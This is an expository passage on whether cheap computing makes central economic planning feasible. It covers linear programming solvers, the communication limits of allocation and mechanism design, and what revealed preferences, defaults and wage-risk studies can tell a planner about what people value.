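Firms routinely deal with this. Kun, who works on such models at Google, says the company's data-centre planning models are often integer linear programmes, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as 1 for paying a set-up cost and 0 for skipping it. Electricity grid operators face the same kind of problem when they decide which power stations to start.

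One way to cope is to relax the problem by allowing partial set-ups. The workshop has enough labour for at most 50 nappies, so the relaxed problem adds a fiftieth of the set-up, or 0.4 units of cloth, to the cloth each nappy uses. This never overstates the cloth a plan needs, so no real plan can beat the best relaxed plan. The best relaxed plan is to make 50 towels, which scores 75 points. That plan is also possible in reality, so it is the best real plan and the planner can stop searching.

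Lu and Applegate say that the problem of scheduling container ships, which involves choosing the ports each ship visits and what it carries, is often too large to solve directly. PDLP can solve a relaxed version, which puts a limit on how much any schedule could improve on the existing rules of thumb. A planner isn't guaranteed to find a schedule that scores close to that limit. But if they find one within 3 per cent of the relaxed score, they know it is good enough for premise 3, which requires only a near-best plan.

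Fixed costs are not an argument for markets, though. As Shalizi points out, they also upset the theorems that say markets are efficient.

### Equilibrium prices and stale plans

Solving a linear programme produces shadow prices along with the plan. It can be much harder to find market prices at which households that live on earnings from their own labour and goods would buy exactly what is on offer, because prices affect incomes, incomes affect purchases, and purchases affect prices. Computer scientists have shown that this problem is hard in the worst case even for some simple preferences, such as wanting goods in fixed proportions. If everyone's income is fixed beforehand, as it roughly is in the labour-token scheme, the fixed-proportions case becomes convex and much easier to solve. Li and colleagues mention market equilibrium among the problems that researchers already solve on GPUs.

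If computers can't find equilibrium prices quickly, it is unclear how real markets would. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which people who trade in pairs get within a given distance of an equilibrium in a time proportional to *n*². But the equilibrium depends on the path they took to it, so it might not be one that a planner or anyone else would have picked.

Plans also go out of date. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (Rahmattalabi, Dexter and colleagues, 2026) describes systems for placing adverts and matching content to users that repeatedly solve problems with billions of variables as the data change. Speed is one difficulty, and another is that a small change in the data can produce a very different plan. If the workshop's surveys put *w* at 1.99 on Monday and 2.01 on Tuesday, the best plan jumps from 33.3 of each to 50 towels and no nappies, although the two plans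 are almost equally good. The paper's solver limits how far the plan can move by adding a small penalty based on the squares of the quantities. As a result, it no longer maximises exactly the score that the planner supplied.

*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) proposed recalculating an economic plan every night from the latest reports by factories and citizens. In simulations, ordinary hardware could plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. This method works out what factories must produce to meet a given demand, which is easier than choosing between demands. Samothrakis calls the objection that a planner would not know what to compute "still very valid", but argues that most people have similar enough priorities for food, shelter, electricity and health.

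### A simulated planner

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compares a computed plan with two simulated markets. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors, ten regions, 140 firms and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner receives a noisy estimate of demand, works out how much each sector must produce (including inputs for other sectors), and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to profit margins, and prices move with excess demand over ten rounds. The second market has smoother prices and more hedging against shortages. A scoring function adds up eleven kinds of loss, such as unmet need, inequality, corruption and pollution, using 25 random sets of weights.

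Over the first ten economies, the average loss was 0.10 for the planner, 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the second market. The figures were almost the same for five more economies. The planner beat the second market under every set of weights, and an automated search found no disruptions that would reverse the result.

Fernández Salguero acknowledges that this doesn't show planning is better. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm, and no firm can enter them. The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, whatever the planner does. It also gives the planner the full table of what each sector needs from the others, every sector's capacity, the list of essential goods and even the "hidden" local information. A real planner would have to collect all of this, partly from managers with reasons to lie.

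The simulation also gives the planner people's preferences, with an average error of about 3 per cent, so the planner never has to find them out. The weights on the eleven losses come from a random number generator. Because the simulation supplies the missing input, it can't be evidence against the missing-input problem. It does confirm that this kind of arithmetic takes little computing time. A separate test of the production equations with 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second.

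### What cheap computing buys

Premise 3 is now close to true for linear problems. Nobody has solved one with 12 billion constraints, but it no longer looks as if that will have to wait until the next century. When a problem includes fixed costs, a planner can often find a good plan and sometimes prove that it is nearly the best, but neither is guaranteed.

Better computing won't correct a wrong objective function, and the resulting loss can be much larger than a solver's error. Suppose a towel is really worth the same as one nappy, but the planner believes it is worth three. The planner makes 50 towels, worth 50 points to users, when 33.3 towels and 33.3 nappies would have been worth 66.7. That loses a quarter of the attainable value even if the calculation is exact, whereas PDLP's tolerance in the large tests was 1 per cent.

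Fast computing makes it easier to follow Koopmans's advice to try several objective functions before committing to one. At 32 minutes a plan, a cluster could produce about 45 plans a day for people to compare. If two sets of weights lead to nearly the same plan, nobody needs to settle which is right, and people have less to report about what they value. But 45 plans can cover only a tiny part of the possible weights on 12 billion goods, and somebody has to choose which weights to try.

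## How much would people have to tell the planner, and would they tell the truth?

Even with an infinitely fast computer, a planner has to get its information from people, and people can only answer so many questions. The strongest formal support for premise 6, that the planner can learn too little from people's choices and statements, comes from research on how much people must communicate, leaving aside how much the planner must calculate. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) models an office that has *L* different items to share out. Each person privately knows what every bundle of items is worth to them in money, and the office wants the allocation with the highest total value. "Value" in this section therefore means preference measured by willingness to pay, which gives more weight to people with more money.

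The office has to ask about bundles because the value of one item can depend on which others a person has. A sewing machine may be useless without a bench to put it on. Since each item is either in a bundle or out of it, *L* items make 2^*L* − 1 bundles, not counting the empty one. Three items make 7 bundles and ten make 1,023. Thirty make 1,073,741,823, and a person who valued one bundle a second without stopping would take about 34 years to finish.

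Nisan and Segal proved that no procedure can always skip most of these questions. Any procedure that always finds the best allocation must also find supporting prices. These set a price for every bundle, possibly different for each person, so that everybody is content with what they get and no other allocation would bring in more money. With two people and no restriction on their values, listing those prices can take as many numbers as one person's complete list of values.

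### Why the office learns prices

Suppose Ann and Bob both want the same sewing machine. To be sure Ann should have it, the office must know that the machine is worth at least as much to her as to Bob. If she has told the office "at least 7" and he has told it "at most 5", then at any price between 5 and 7 she would buy the machine and he wouldn't, so the office now knows a supporting price, whatever questions it asked.

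The same reasoning works for many items. Several lists of values will still be consistent with what Ann told the office. For each bundle, the office works out the most it could be worth to her beyond the bundle she received, and charges her that much extra for it. It does the same for Bob. At these prices neither wants to switch. Because Ann answers only from her own values and Bob only from his, any of her remaining lists could go with any of his. The office's allocation must be the best for every such pair, so for any other allocation, the most Ann could gain plus the most Bob could gain can't be more than zero. Those gains are the extra charges, so the office couldn't collect more money by choosing differently.

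To see why so many prices are necessary, suppose there is also a bench to allocate. Ann values the machine at 3, the bench at 4 and the pair at 10. Bob values the machine at 6, the bench at 7 and the pair at 10. Every way of sharing them out is worth a total of 10. If Ann instead values the machine at 5, Bob values the bench at 5 and the other values stay the same, every allocation is still worth 10.

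| | Bob values the bench at 7 | Bob values the bench at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann values the machine at 3 | Every allocation is worth 10 | Machine to Ann and bench to Bob is worth 8; the rest are worth 10 |
| Ann values the machine at 5 | Machine to Ann and bench to Bob is worth 12; the rest are worth 10 | Every allocation is worth 10 |

Suppose the office heard the same answers in both tied cases. Then Ann gives the same answers whether her number is 3 or 5, and Bob gives the same answers whether his is 7 or 5. The office therefore hears those answers in the other two cases as well, and makes the same decision in all four. But giving the machine to Ann and the bench to Bob is the only right decision in one of those other two cases and the only wrong decision in the remaining one. So the answers the office hears must differ between the two tied cases.

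For any list of values Ann might have, there is a possible Bob whose values make all allocations tie. He values each bundle at what Ann would lose if someone removed it from the full set. The argument therefore works for any two of Ann's possible lists, so there must be at least as many different conversations as lists.

This proof holds no matter how fast anyone can calculate. Nisan and Segal thought communication was a worse bottleneck than calculation in practice too, since solvers could already find exact solutions to problems with hundreds of items. They also described a billion numbers as more than any human or machine could communicate, which is no longer true of machines. A program that already had Ann's values, such as a language model that answers for her, could send all billion in minutes. But at 100 items the list has about 10^30 entries, which is more than any machine could send.

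The bound applies to markets as much as to planners. A market with one price for each item can't guarantee the best allocation when items interact like this, and a planning board that announces prices, as Lange's did, is in no worse a position than an auctioneer. So the theorem is evidence that collecting people's values can take a great deal of communication, but not that private owners would collect them better.

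### When short reports are enough

The theorem concerns the worst case. When people's values are simpler, they can tell the office far less. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) summarises later research. In the table, a "short" report is one whose length grows as a fixed power of the number of items, not exponentially, and everyone is assumed to answer honestly.

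| What people's values are like | Finding the best allocation | What short reports can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A bundle is worth the sum of its items | One number per item | The best allocation |
| Items are substitutes: a dearer bench never puts anyone off the machine | Short reports | The best allocation |
| An item adds less the more a person already has | Exponentially long reports | At least half the best total |
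| All items are identical | One number for each quantity | The best allocation |
| No restriction | One number per bundle | Roughly 1/√*L* of the best total |

When items are identical, people can report far less if the planner accepts a small loss of value. Suppose two people are sharing a million towels and would each pay the same amount for all of them. Finding the exact best division could require them to report a million numbers. Each could instead report the 20 quantities at which their value reaches one twentieth of its maximum, two twentieths, and so on. This takes about 400 bits per person, and the planner loses at most a tenth of the attainable value.

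Approximation doesn't help nearly as much when values are unrestricted. With two people, the office can always secure half the best possible total value by selling everything as one lot to whoever values it more. Nisan and Segal showed that guaranteeing anything better than half can require exponentially long messages. With 40 items it takes at least 138 billion bits, which would take 164 years of continuous typing.

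Older results for ordinary goods are much more encouraging. Leonid Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, tried to formalise Hayek's claim that prices summarise what people know. They assumed that preferences are convex, meaning that people like a mixture of two equally good baskets at least as much as either basket. Under that assumption, no procedure can verify an efficient allocation with smaller messages than market prices require (leaving out procedures that pack many numbers into one by a coding trick). James Jordan later showed that any other procedure that does this with equally small messages can leave somebody worse off than if they had not taken part. The message contains a price for each good and the quantities people trade, so its length grows with the number of goods rather than the number of bundles. These results are about checking a proposed allocation. Somebody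 still has to find the right prices, perhaps by trial and error as in Lange's scheme.

Towels, nappies and most other shop goods are much closer to this convex case than to the worst case. The exponential bound is a serious problem where items are few, large and interdependent, as with radio licences, airport landing slots or a student's timetable.

Even there, the proof relies on people carrying around a billion unrelated numbers in their heads, which nobody does. If Ann's values follow from some short rule, she could send the rule instead. Nisan and Segal don't claim that their hard cases are realistic, and they leave it to anyone who proposes an auction to describe the preferences for which it works well. Premise 6 therefore depends heavily on whether people can state the rule behind their own preferences.

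### Forms and follow-up questions

A bidding language is a form that lets people describe many bundles with a few numbers. The Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, tested one in a laboratory in 2011. It asked students to score each of 25 course sections from 1 to 100 and let them add or subtract points for any pair of courses. The system added up the points to rank roughly 50,000 possible timetables. Each student could enter at most 325 numbers, and most entered far fewer.

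A short form can't express every preference. A student who wants at most one of ten similar courses has to enter 45 penalties, one for each pair. A student who wants at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday can't enter that preference at all.

Another way to shorten reports is to let each question depend on earlier answers. Large auctions of radio spectrum already do this by announcing prices, asking each company what it would buy, and raising the prices of whatever too many companies want. Some take more than 100 rounds. According to *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024), companies find these questions easier to answer than questions about what a random bundle is worth, and the answers are more useful early on. But in some cases, no number of questions about prices gets the auction much above half the attainable value, because the answers never reveal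 how much a bidder would pay for a bundle it didn't choose.

Their design therefore starts with prices and then asks for the values of particular bundles, using a neural network trained on each bidder's earlier answers to pick the next question. In simulated auctions it needed up to 58 per cent fewer questions than earlier designs and cut the lost value by as much as a factor of ten. It offers no guarantee that holds for every possible set of values, and the theorem rules out such a guarantee.

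### Honest votes

So far everyone has answered truthfully, but people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. Suppose seven neighbours vote on three plans for the workshop: all towels, all nappies or the mixture. The plan with the most votes wins, and the chair breaks ties in favour of towels. Three neighbours want towels and three want nappies. Dan, the seventh, likes the mixture best and towels least. If he votes honestly, towels and nappies tie and he gets towels. If he votes for nappies, they win by four votes to three, and he prefers that result.

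A better voting rule can't remove this problem in general. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a result that Mark Satterthwaite reached independently, now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers every voting rule that leaves nothing to chance, lets people rank the options in any order and allows at least three different options to win. If honesty is always every voter's best policy under such a rule, then the rule makes one voter a dictator, whose favourite always wins. (Arrow's better-known theorem is about combining rankings even when everyone is honest.)

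The theorem means only that some voter would sometimes gain by lying, not that people will lie in every vote. It also doesn't apply if the planner knows enough about people's preferences in advance. If the neighbours' plans lie on a line from towels to nappies, and everyone likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite, the planner can ask for favourites and choose the middle answer of the seven, which is the mixture. A towel-lover who lied could only leave the result alone or push it towards nappies. This method doesn't extend to plans that cover thousands of goods, because those plans don't lie on a line.

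### Paying for the truth

Payments can also encourage people to tell the truth. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, credit William Vickrey with showing in 1961 that the right pricing rule makes it best for bidders to report their values truthfully, even when they know how the auctioneer will use the reports. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later generalised the idea. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, the office chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their presence causes everyone else.

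Suppose Ann now needs the machine and the bench together. She would pay 10 for the pair and nothing for either alone. Bob would pay 6 for the machine and Cara 7 for the bench. The best allocation gives Bob the machine and Cara the bench, for a total value of 13. If Bob had not taken part, the office would have given Ann the pair, worth 10. With Bob there, the others get only Cara's 7. So Bob pays 10 − 7 = 3, and by the same reasoning Cara pays 10 − 6 = 4.

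Bob can't gain by lying on his own, because his payment doesn't depend on the number he reports. If he claims 20 for the machine, he still pays 3. If he claims 2, Ann wins and he misses out on a machine worth 3 more to him than he would have paid.

The rule has drawbacks, though. The office collects only 7 for things that Ann would have bought for 10. It also can't freely refund the money to the bidders, because a refund that depends on their reports may give them a new reason to lie. And the rule is vulnerable to bidders who lie together. If Bob and Cara both claim 10, each pays nothing, and this would work even if the items were really worth only 1 to each of them.

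The rule also requires finding the best allocation, with all the communication that takes. Calculating the payments takes more, because the office has to know what would have happened without each person. Nisan and Segal put the increase at no more than a factor of *N* + 1 for *N* people. If the office settles for a good allocation instead of the best one, the usual payments may no longer make honesty each person's best choice. For unrestricted values, Qiu reports that the best known procedure that keeps people honest without using chance guarantees only about (log *L*)/*L* of the best total value for *L* items. With 1,024 items and ignoring constant factors, that is about a hundredth, compared with a thirty-second when the office can assume people are honest.

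Getting people to tell the truth can require more communication. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) constructs a decision that two people can reach with a very short exchange, but working out any payments that make honesty worthwhile requires an exponentially longer one. One person sends a short message, and the other, who has a lot of private information, picks the outcome. The right payment depends on nearly all of that information, so the second person has to reveal most of it.

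That example is artificial, but Qiu found a related difficulty for substitutes, one of the easy cases in the table. The VCG rule works there with short messages if each person can count on the others to follow the procedure. Qiu showed that if honesty must be best no matter how the others behave, no procedure that uses short messages and leaves nothing to chance can guarantee any fixed share of the best total as the number of items grows. The proof assumes that taking part never leaves anyone worse off and that the office doesn't pay people. Honesty can fail to be best because, in a conversation with several rounds, Bob can make his later answers depend on what Ann said earlier, and he might respond to her honest answer in a way that hurts her. This matters less if people mostly look after their own interests than if some are spiteful or confused.

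### Timetables without money

Universities don't let students buy places on courses with real money, so they can't use VCG payments. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that in this setting, only dictatorships are efficient and give students no reason to lie. Wharton's compromise is to give students nearly equal budgets of pretend money and ask them to report their preferences. A computer then looks for prices at which the courses roughly fill up, and buys each student the best timetable they can afford. With enough students, nobody can noticeably move the prices, so there is little to gain by lying.

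The formal guarantee holds only when there are far more students than possible rankings of timetables, which is an enormous number. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, therefore used real students' reports and had a program search for lies that would get a student a better timetable. The program found few or none at two schools, but at a third it found a simple one that the researchers had failed to predict in more than a year of work. They traced the weakness to courses with spare places. A student will get such a course anyway, so she can safely understate how much she likes it, which makes her appear to envy other students' timetables. Adding a constraint made useful lies much harder to find.

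The search was possible only because the calculation had become much faster. It used to take a fleet of cloud servers about a day, and now the hardest real cases take under an hour on a laptop. The students' reports have not improved nearly as much.

### Can people report what they want?

Before Wharton adopted the system, *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) tested whether honest students could use the form. Budish and Kessler recruited 132 of the school's MBA students for eight sessions. Each student tried to build a good timetable from the 25 course sections, once with the new system and once with the school's existing auction, in which students bid points. They had ten minutes to enter their scores in the new system.

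Afterwards the students saw up to 19 pairs of timetables and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the students' true preferences, because comparing two timetables is much easier than scoring a catalogue. They then checked whether the scores ranked each pair the same way.

The scores contradicted the choices in 15.6 per cent of 1,661 comparisons, and three quarters of the students had at least one contradiction. When students strongly preferred one timetable, the rate fell to 7.9 per cent. Most mistakes were small, with a median gap of 38 points, less than half the value of one favourite course. Students had most trouble reporting how strong their preferences were. When the order of a student's favourite courses was enough to settle a comparison, the contradiction rate was about 21 percentage points lower than when the exact scores mattered.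 Part of that difference is probably because the first kind of comparison is easier anyway, but it is still a problem for a planner that needs to know how strongly people prefer one option to another.

Students also left out a lot. On average, they scored only half the courses and made about one of 300 possible pair adjustments, and the median student made no adjustments.

These errors removed much of the new system's advantage, though the reports were accurate enough for it to beat the old auction. In the direct choices, 56 students preferred their timetable from the new system and 42 preferred the one from the auction. (The others got the same timetable twice or gave inconsistent answers.) If the reported scores had been accurate, the split would have been 79 to 35. The new system also led to less envy of other students' timetables for 40 students and more for 23; based on the scores, the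 numbers would have been 35 and 4. The 56 to 42 result is statistically weak, with a one-sided p-value of 0.09, although the new system came out ahead in six of the eight sessions and tied in the other two.

The students might have reported more carefully with more time and a real timetable at stake. But the choices used to check their reports were not fully consistent either. Budish and Kessler asked students to compare their two final timetables at both the start and the end of the series. Of the 115 students whose timetables differed, 17 changed their answer. Some may have been indifferent, since the form didn't allow a tie. Some of the 15.6 per cent therefore probably reflects inconsistent choices rather than inaccurate scores.

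Wharton adopted the system in 2013 and trained students to think about how strongly they preferred one course to another. The share who were satisfied with their timetable rose from 45 to 64 per cent in the first year. (Budish later became a director and part-owner of the company that sells the system.)

Students find comparing timetables easier than scoring courses, so Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues propose asking them to make some comparisons after they fill in the form. Their system builds a model of each student from the scores, then picks the pairs of timetables that would do most to correct the model when the student compares them. In simulations based on the Wharton experiment, ten such questions raised the average student's utility by 7 to 11 per cent and the worst-off student's by 17 to 29 per cent. Real students might gain less if they change their minds about comparisons as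 often as those 17 did.

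## What do people's choices reveal about what they value?

The Wharton students found it easier to choose between two timetables than to score a catalogue. Shoppers make similar comparisons every day without a planner asking them anything. Revealed preference theory is an attempt to infer what people want from such choices, so "utility" in this section means preference.

The American economist Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938. As Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Samuelson wanted to rid economics of utility, which many economists thought nobody could measure, and to base the theory of demand on observable behaviour alone. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger consistency condition implies everything about demand that the older, utility-based theory does. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function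 from a finite list of purchases.

### From purchases to a utility function

If a household buys one basket when it could have afforded another, the basket it bought is revealed preferred to the other. If the other was strictly cheaper, the preference is strict, because the household could have bought that basket and had money left for more of something. Samuelson's condition rules out two baskets each being revealed preferred to the other. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to chains. If A is revealed preferred to B, and B to C, the household must not buy C when A is strictly cheaper.

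Suppose two households shop for towels and nappies in two different weeks.

| | Towel price | Nappy price | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of their other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiths, week 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 towels, 2 nappies | 10 | 9 |
| Smiths, week 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 towels, 3 nappies | 9 | 14 |
| Joneses, week 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 towels, 4 nappies | 10 | 8 |
| Joneses, week 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 towels, 2 nappies | 10 | 8 |

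The Smiths pass. In week 1 they bought a basket costing 10 when they could have had another for 9, so they prefer the one they bought. In week 2 their week 1 basket would have cost 14, more than they spent, so buying something else doesn't contradict their earlier choice. The Joneses fail because each week the basket they bought cost more than the one they bought in the other week would have. If more is better, no utility function fits both of their purchases.

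Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out Afriat's theorem. Purchases satisfy GARP exactly when every purchase *t* can have a score *u*ₜ and a positive number *λ*ₜ, roughly the value of an extra unit of money at the time, such that for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of *t* − cost of basket *t* at those prices)

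Finding these numbers is itself a linear programme. For the Smiths, let both *λ*s be 1 and give the second basket a score of 0. The first basket must then score at least 1 and at most 5. If it scores 1, Afriat's construction gives any basket of *t* towels and *n* nappies a score equal to

the smaller of *t* + 2*n* − 9 and 2*t* + *n* − 9

Each half is the cost of the basket at one week's prices, minus a constant. With 10 to spend in week 1, the Smiths could afford no basket that scores above 1, the score of the one they bought. With 9 to spend in week 2, they could afford none that scores above 0, again the score of the one they bought.

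An optimiser could use this as an objective function. But if the first basket scores 5 instead, the first half becomes *t* + 2*n* − 5, and the new function fits the Smiths' purchases just as well. Under the first function, the Smiths would rather have 2 towels and 7 nappies, which scores 2, than 6 towels and 2 nappies, which scores 1. Under the second, the same baskets score 2 and 5, so the preference is reversed.

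Some features of the inferred utility function come from the method rather than the shopper. Any purchases at fixed prices that satisfy GARP also fit a utility function under which people like mixtures, so such purchases can't show that someone dislikes mixtures. The encouraging results about market prices assumed that people like mixtures. Choices from other kinds of menu can test this assumption, and *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) gives an algorithm for doing so. The theory also has to assume that more is better, because otherwise any purchases could be explained by indifference between all baskets.

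### How consistent are real people?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account, where giving up a point in one account added more or less than one point to the other. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal odds. At the end, it picked one round, and participants received a euro for every four points in the account chosen in that round.

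Only 22.8 per cent of people had no GARP violations. To measure how serious the violations were, Choi and colleagues calculated how far they would have to shrink each person's budgets before the contradictions disappeared. The Joneses would score 0.8, because the baskets they turned down would have cost 8 of the 10 they spent. The average person scored 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random, and 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a common threshold for being close to consistent. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics.

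Someone can be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. A person who puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect consistency score, even though in many rounds the red account would have paid more at the same odds. Choi and colleagues therefore added a copy of each person's choices with the colours swapped, which should make no difference to the score of somebody who cares only about the money. With these copies included, the average score fell to 0.733.

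The evidence from real shopping is less clear. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China with the same customers' choices in an experiment much like the Dutch one. In the experiment, 28.2 per cent of customers had no violations, compared with 15.5 per cent in the supermarket. The average consistency scores were almost equal, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a customer's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other.

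The supermarket scores are also weaker evidence of consistency than they look. Chen and colleagues shuffled how each customer had divided their spending, so that January's split between meat and vegetables might be paired with June's prices. Only about 23 per cent of customers were significantly more consistent than their own shuffled records, compared with 77 per cent in the experiment. Somebody who spends roughly the same share on meat every month will score well with or without the shuffling.

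A violation isn't necessarily a mistake, since the Joneses may have needed fewer nappies in week 2. Murray Rothbard, an Austrian-school economist, objected to Samuelson's method because comparing purchases from different weeks assumes that tastes haven't changed in between. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help the planner much, because if the Joneses' tastes change from week to week, last week's purchases are a poor guide to next week's plan.

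### One purchase, many explanations

Even perfectly consistent choices leave much about people's values uncertain, because choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. Beck uses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions, and a planner who concludes the same will send him more wasabi.

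The same problem affects ordinary purchases. Suppose a parent pays 4 extra for nappies that are supposed to prevent a rash. If the parent thinks the nappies cut the chance of a rash by 10 percentage points, avoiding a rash must be worth at least 40 to them. If the parent thinks the nappies cut it by 80 points, avoiding a rash need only be worth 5. A planner deciding whether to supply a cream that costs 20 and always works needs to know which the parent believes, but the receipt is the same in both cases. The Dutch experiment avoided this problem by telling everyone the odds. Machines that infer goals from behaviour also face this problem.

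Choices also give no direct evidence about options that weren't available. The Smiths' purchases couldn't show which of the two utility functions was right, because 2 towels and 7 nappies would have cost 16 in week 1 and 11 in week 2, and they never had that much to spend. Economists usually fill such gaps by assuming a family of utility functions, picking the one that best fits the observed choices, and using it to predict the rest. That can work well for a small change in the price of towels. But if a planner wants to know how much people would use buses in a town that has never had any, the prediction will depend heavily on which family of functions the planner assumed.

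For choices without risk, the numbers in Afriat's construction show only the order in which someone ranks the options. Multiplying all the Smiths' scores and *λ*s by ten changes nothing they would buy. Under further assumptions, risky choices can also show the relative size of the gaps between outcomes for one person. In the Dutch experiment, someone who always splits the points equally avoids all risk, while someone who puts everything in the cheaper account gets the highest average payout but risks getting nothing. Even risky choices don't show how one person's gaps compare with another's, because two people could make identical choices throughout their lives while one gets ten times as much out of everything. Money provides a common unit, but willingness to pay rises with wealth.

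Finally, people can't buy some goods on their own. Suppose a filter on a factory chimney costs 1,000, and each of the 300 households nearby would pay 5 for cleaner air. Together they value the filter at 1,500, but no household would buy it alone, so sales records show no demand. A planner could check whether houses cost more on streets with cleaner air, though better schools or shorter journeys to work could also raise prices there.

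### Changing the form

Choices can also depend on details that should have little to do with what people want. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health-care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up to join, and choose how much of their pay to save and how to invest it. After that, the company automatically enrolled new employees at 3 per cent of pay, in a low-risk money market fund, unless they opted out. Anyone could change the rate or the fund at any time.

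After 3 to 15 months at the company, 37 per cent of employees hired in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86 per cent of those hired in the year after it. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but Madrian and Shea found that this made little or no difference.

The default also affected how much people saved. About 76 per cent of the automatically enrolled participants were saving at the default rate of 3 per cent, which only 11 per cent of participants in the earlier group had chosen. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 per cent of the new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate, usually a higher one, but stayed at 3 per cent because it was the default.

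A planner who looked only at the earlier group would conclude that most new employees would rather have the cash now, but would conclude the opposite from the later group alone. From the earlier group, the planner might also conclude that black employees cared less about saving, since 22 per cent of them had joined compared with 43 per cent of white employees. Under automatic enrolment, the figures were 81 and 88 per cent.

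Madrian and Shea think that some employees put off the decision and others took the default as advice from the company. Someone who took it as advice had changed their beliefs about how much to save, so accepting the default might still reflect a stable preference for a comfortable retirement. But the enrolment records don't distinguish those employees from the ones who never opened the letter. The study covers one company over about two years, so it doesn't show how many people would still be at 3 per cent a decade later.

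### What dangerous work pays

Governments already use choices to put a price on things that nobody sells, including safety. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,420 more a year. If 10,000 people take the riskier job, together they earn an extra $14.2 million a year, and on average one of them dies each year because of the extra risk. Economists call the $14.2 million the value of a statistical life. Real studies compare many workers' wages and adjust for differences in education, experience and type of work.

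The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The method hasn't changed since 2013, so the increase comes entirely from higher prices and real incomes.

The underlying estimates vary a lot. In its 2013 guidance, the U.S. Department of Transportation told analysts to repeat their calculations with values of $5.2 million and $12.9 million per life saved. A $7 million crash barrier expected to save one life would fail a cost-benefit test at the lower value but pass at the higher one.

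These figures have the same weaknesses as other inferences from choices. If the workers in the example believe the extra risk is 2 in 10,000, their $1,420 implies a value of $7.1 million instead of $14.2 million. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than most, or have no better offer. Hardly anyone would accept certain death for $14.2 million, so the figure applies only to small risks.

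Wages can't directly show what safety is worth to people who don't work, such as children, and children's own choices won't show it either. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's safety at twice the adult figure. According to the Federal Register (2026), W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has written many of the wage studies, objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

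### Is preference just choice?

Some economists define preference as a pattern in what people choose, which avoids the question of what lies behind a choice. On this definition, "Ann prefers towels to nappies" means only that she takes towels when she could have either. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this with the older view, in which people choose in order to satisfy preferences they already have.

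In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) asked why, on the newer view, anyone should expect choices to be consistent. Taking towels on Monday and nappies on Tuesday is contradictory only if both choices are supposed to express something that stayed the same. Conditions such as GARP seem reasonable because we already think people have preferences that guide what they do.

Sen also argued that people sometimes act against their own preferences for moral reasons. In his example, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent out of loyalty, an observer will conclude that each prefers silence, although each would have liked the shorter sentence. Similarly, someone who gives up a career to look after a parent could have preferred to keep working.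 A planner who assumes that the choice shows the person's preference may never think of offering help.

According to Hédoin's *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, modern defenders of Samuelson's approach consider Sen's arguments harmless. If "preference" only summarises behaviour, it can summarise loyal behaviour as well as any other kind. That seems adequate for predicting what the prisoners will do, but a planner also needs to know what would be good to give them.

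Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that economists don't define preference by choice and couldn't, though some say they do. In practice they treat preferences as states of mind that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. If Sam reads the label and puts the wasabi back, we would naturally say that he has learned something and his tastes haven't changed. If his choices were his preferences, his preferences would have changed. Beck adds that economists often use preferences to explain choices, which wouldn't work if the two were identical, because "he chose it because he preferred it" would mean only that he chose it because he chose it.

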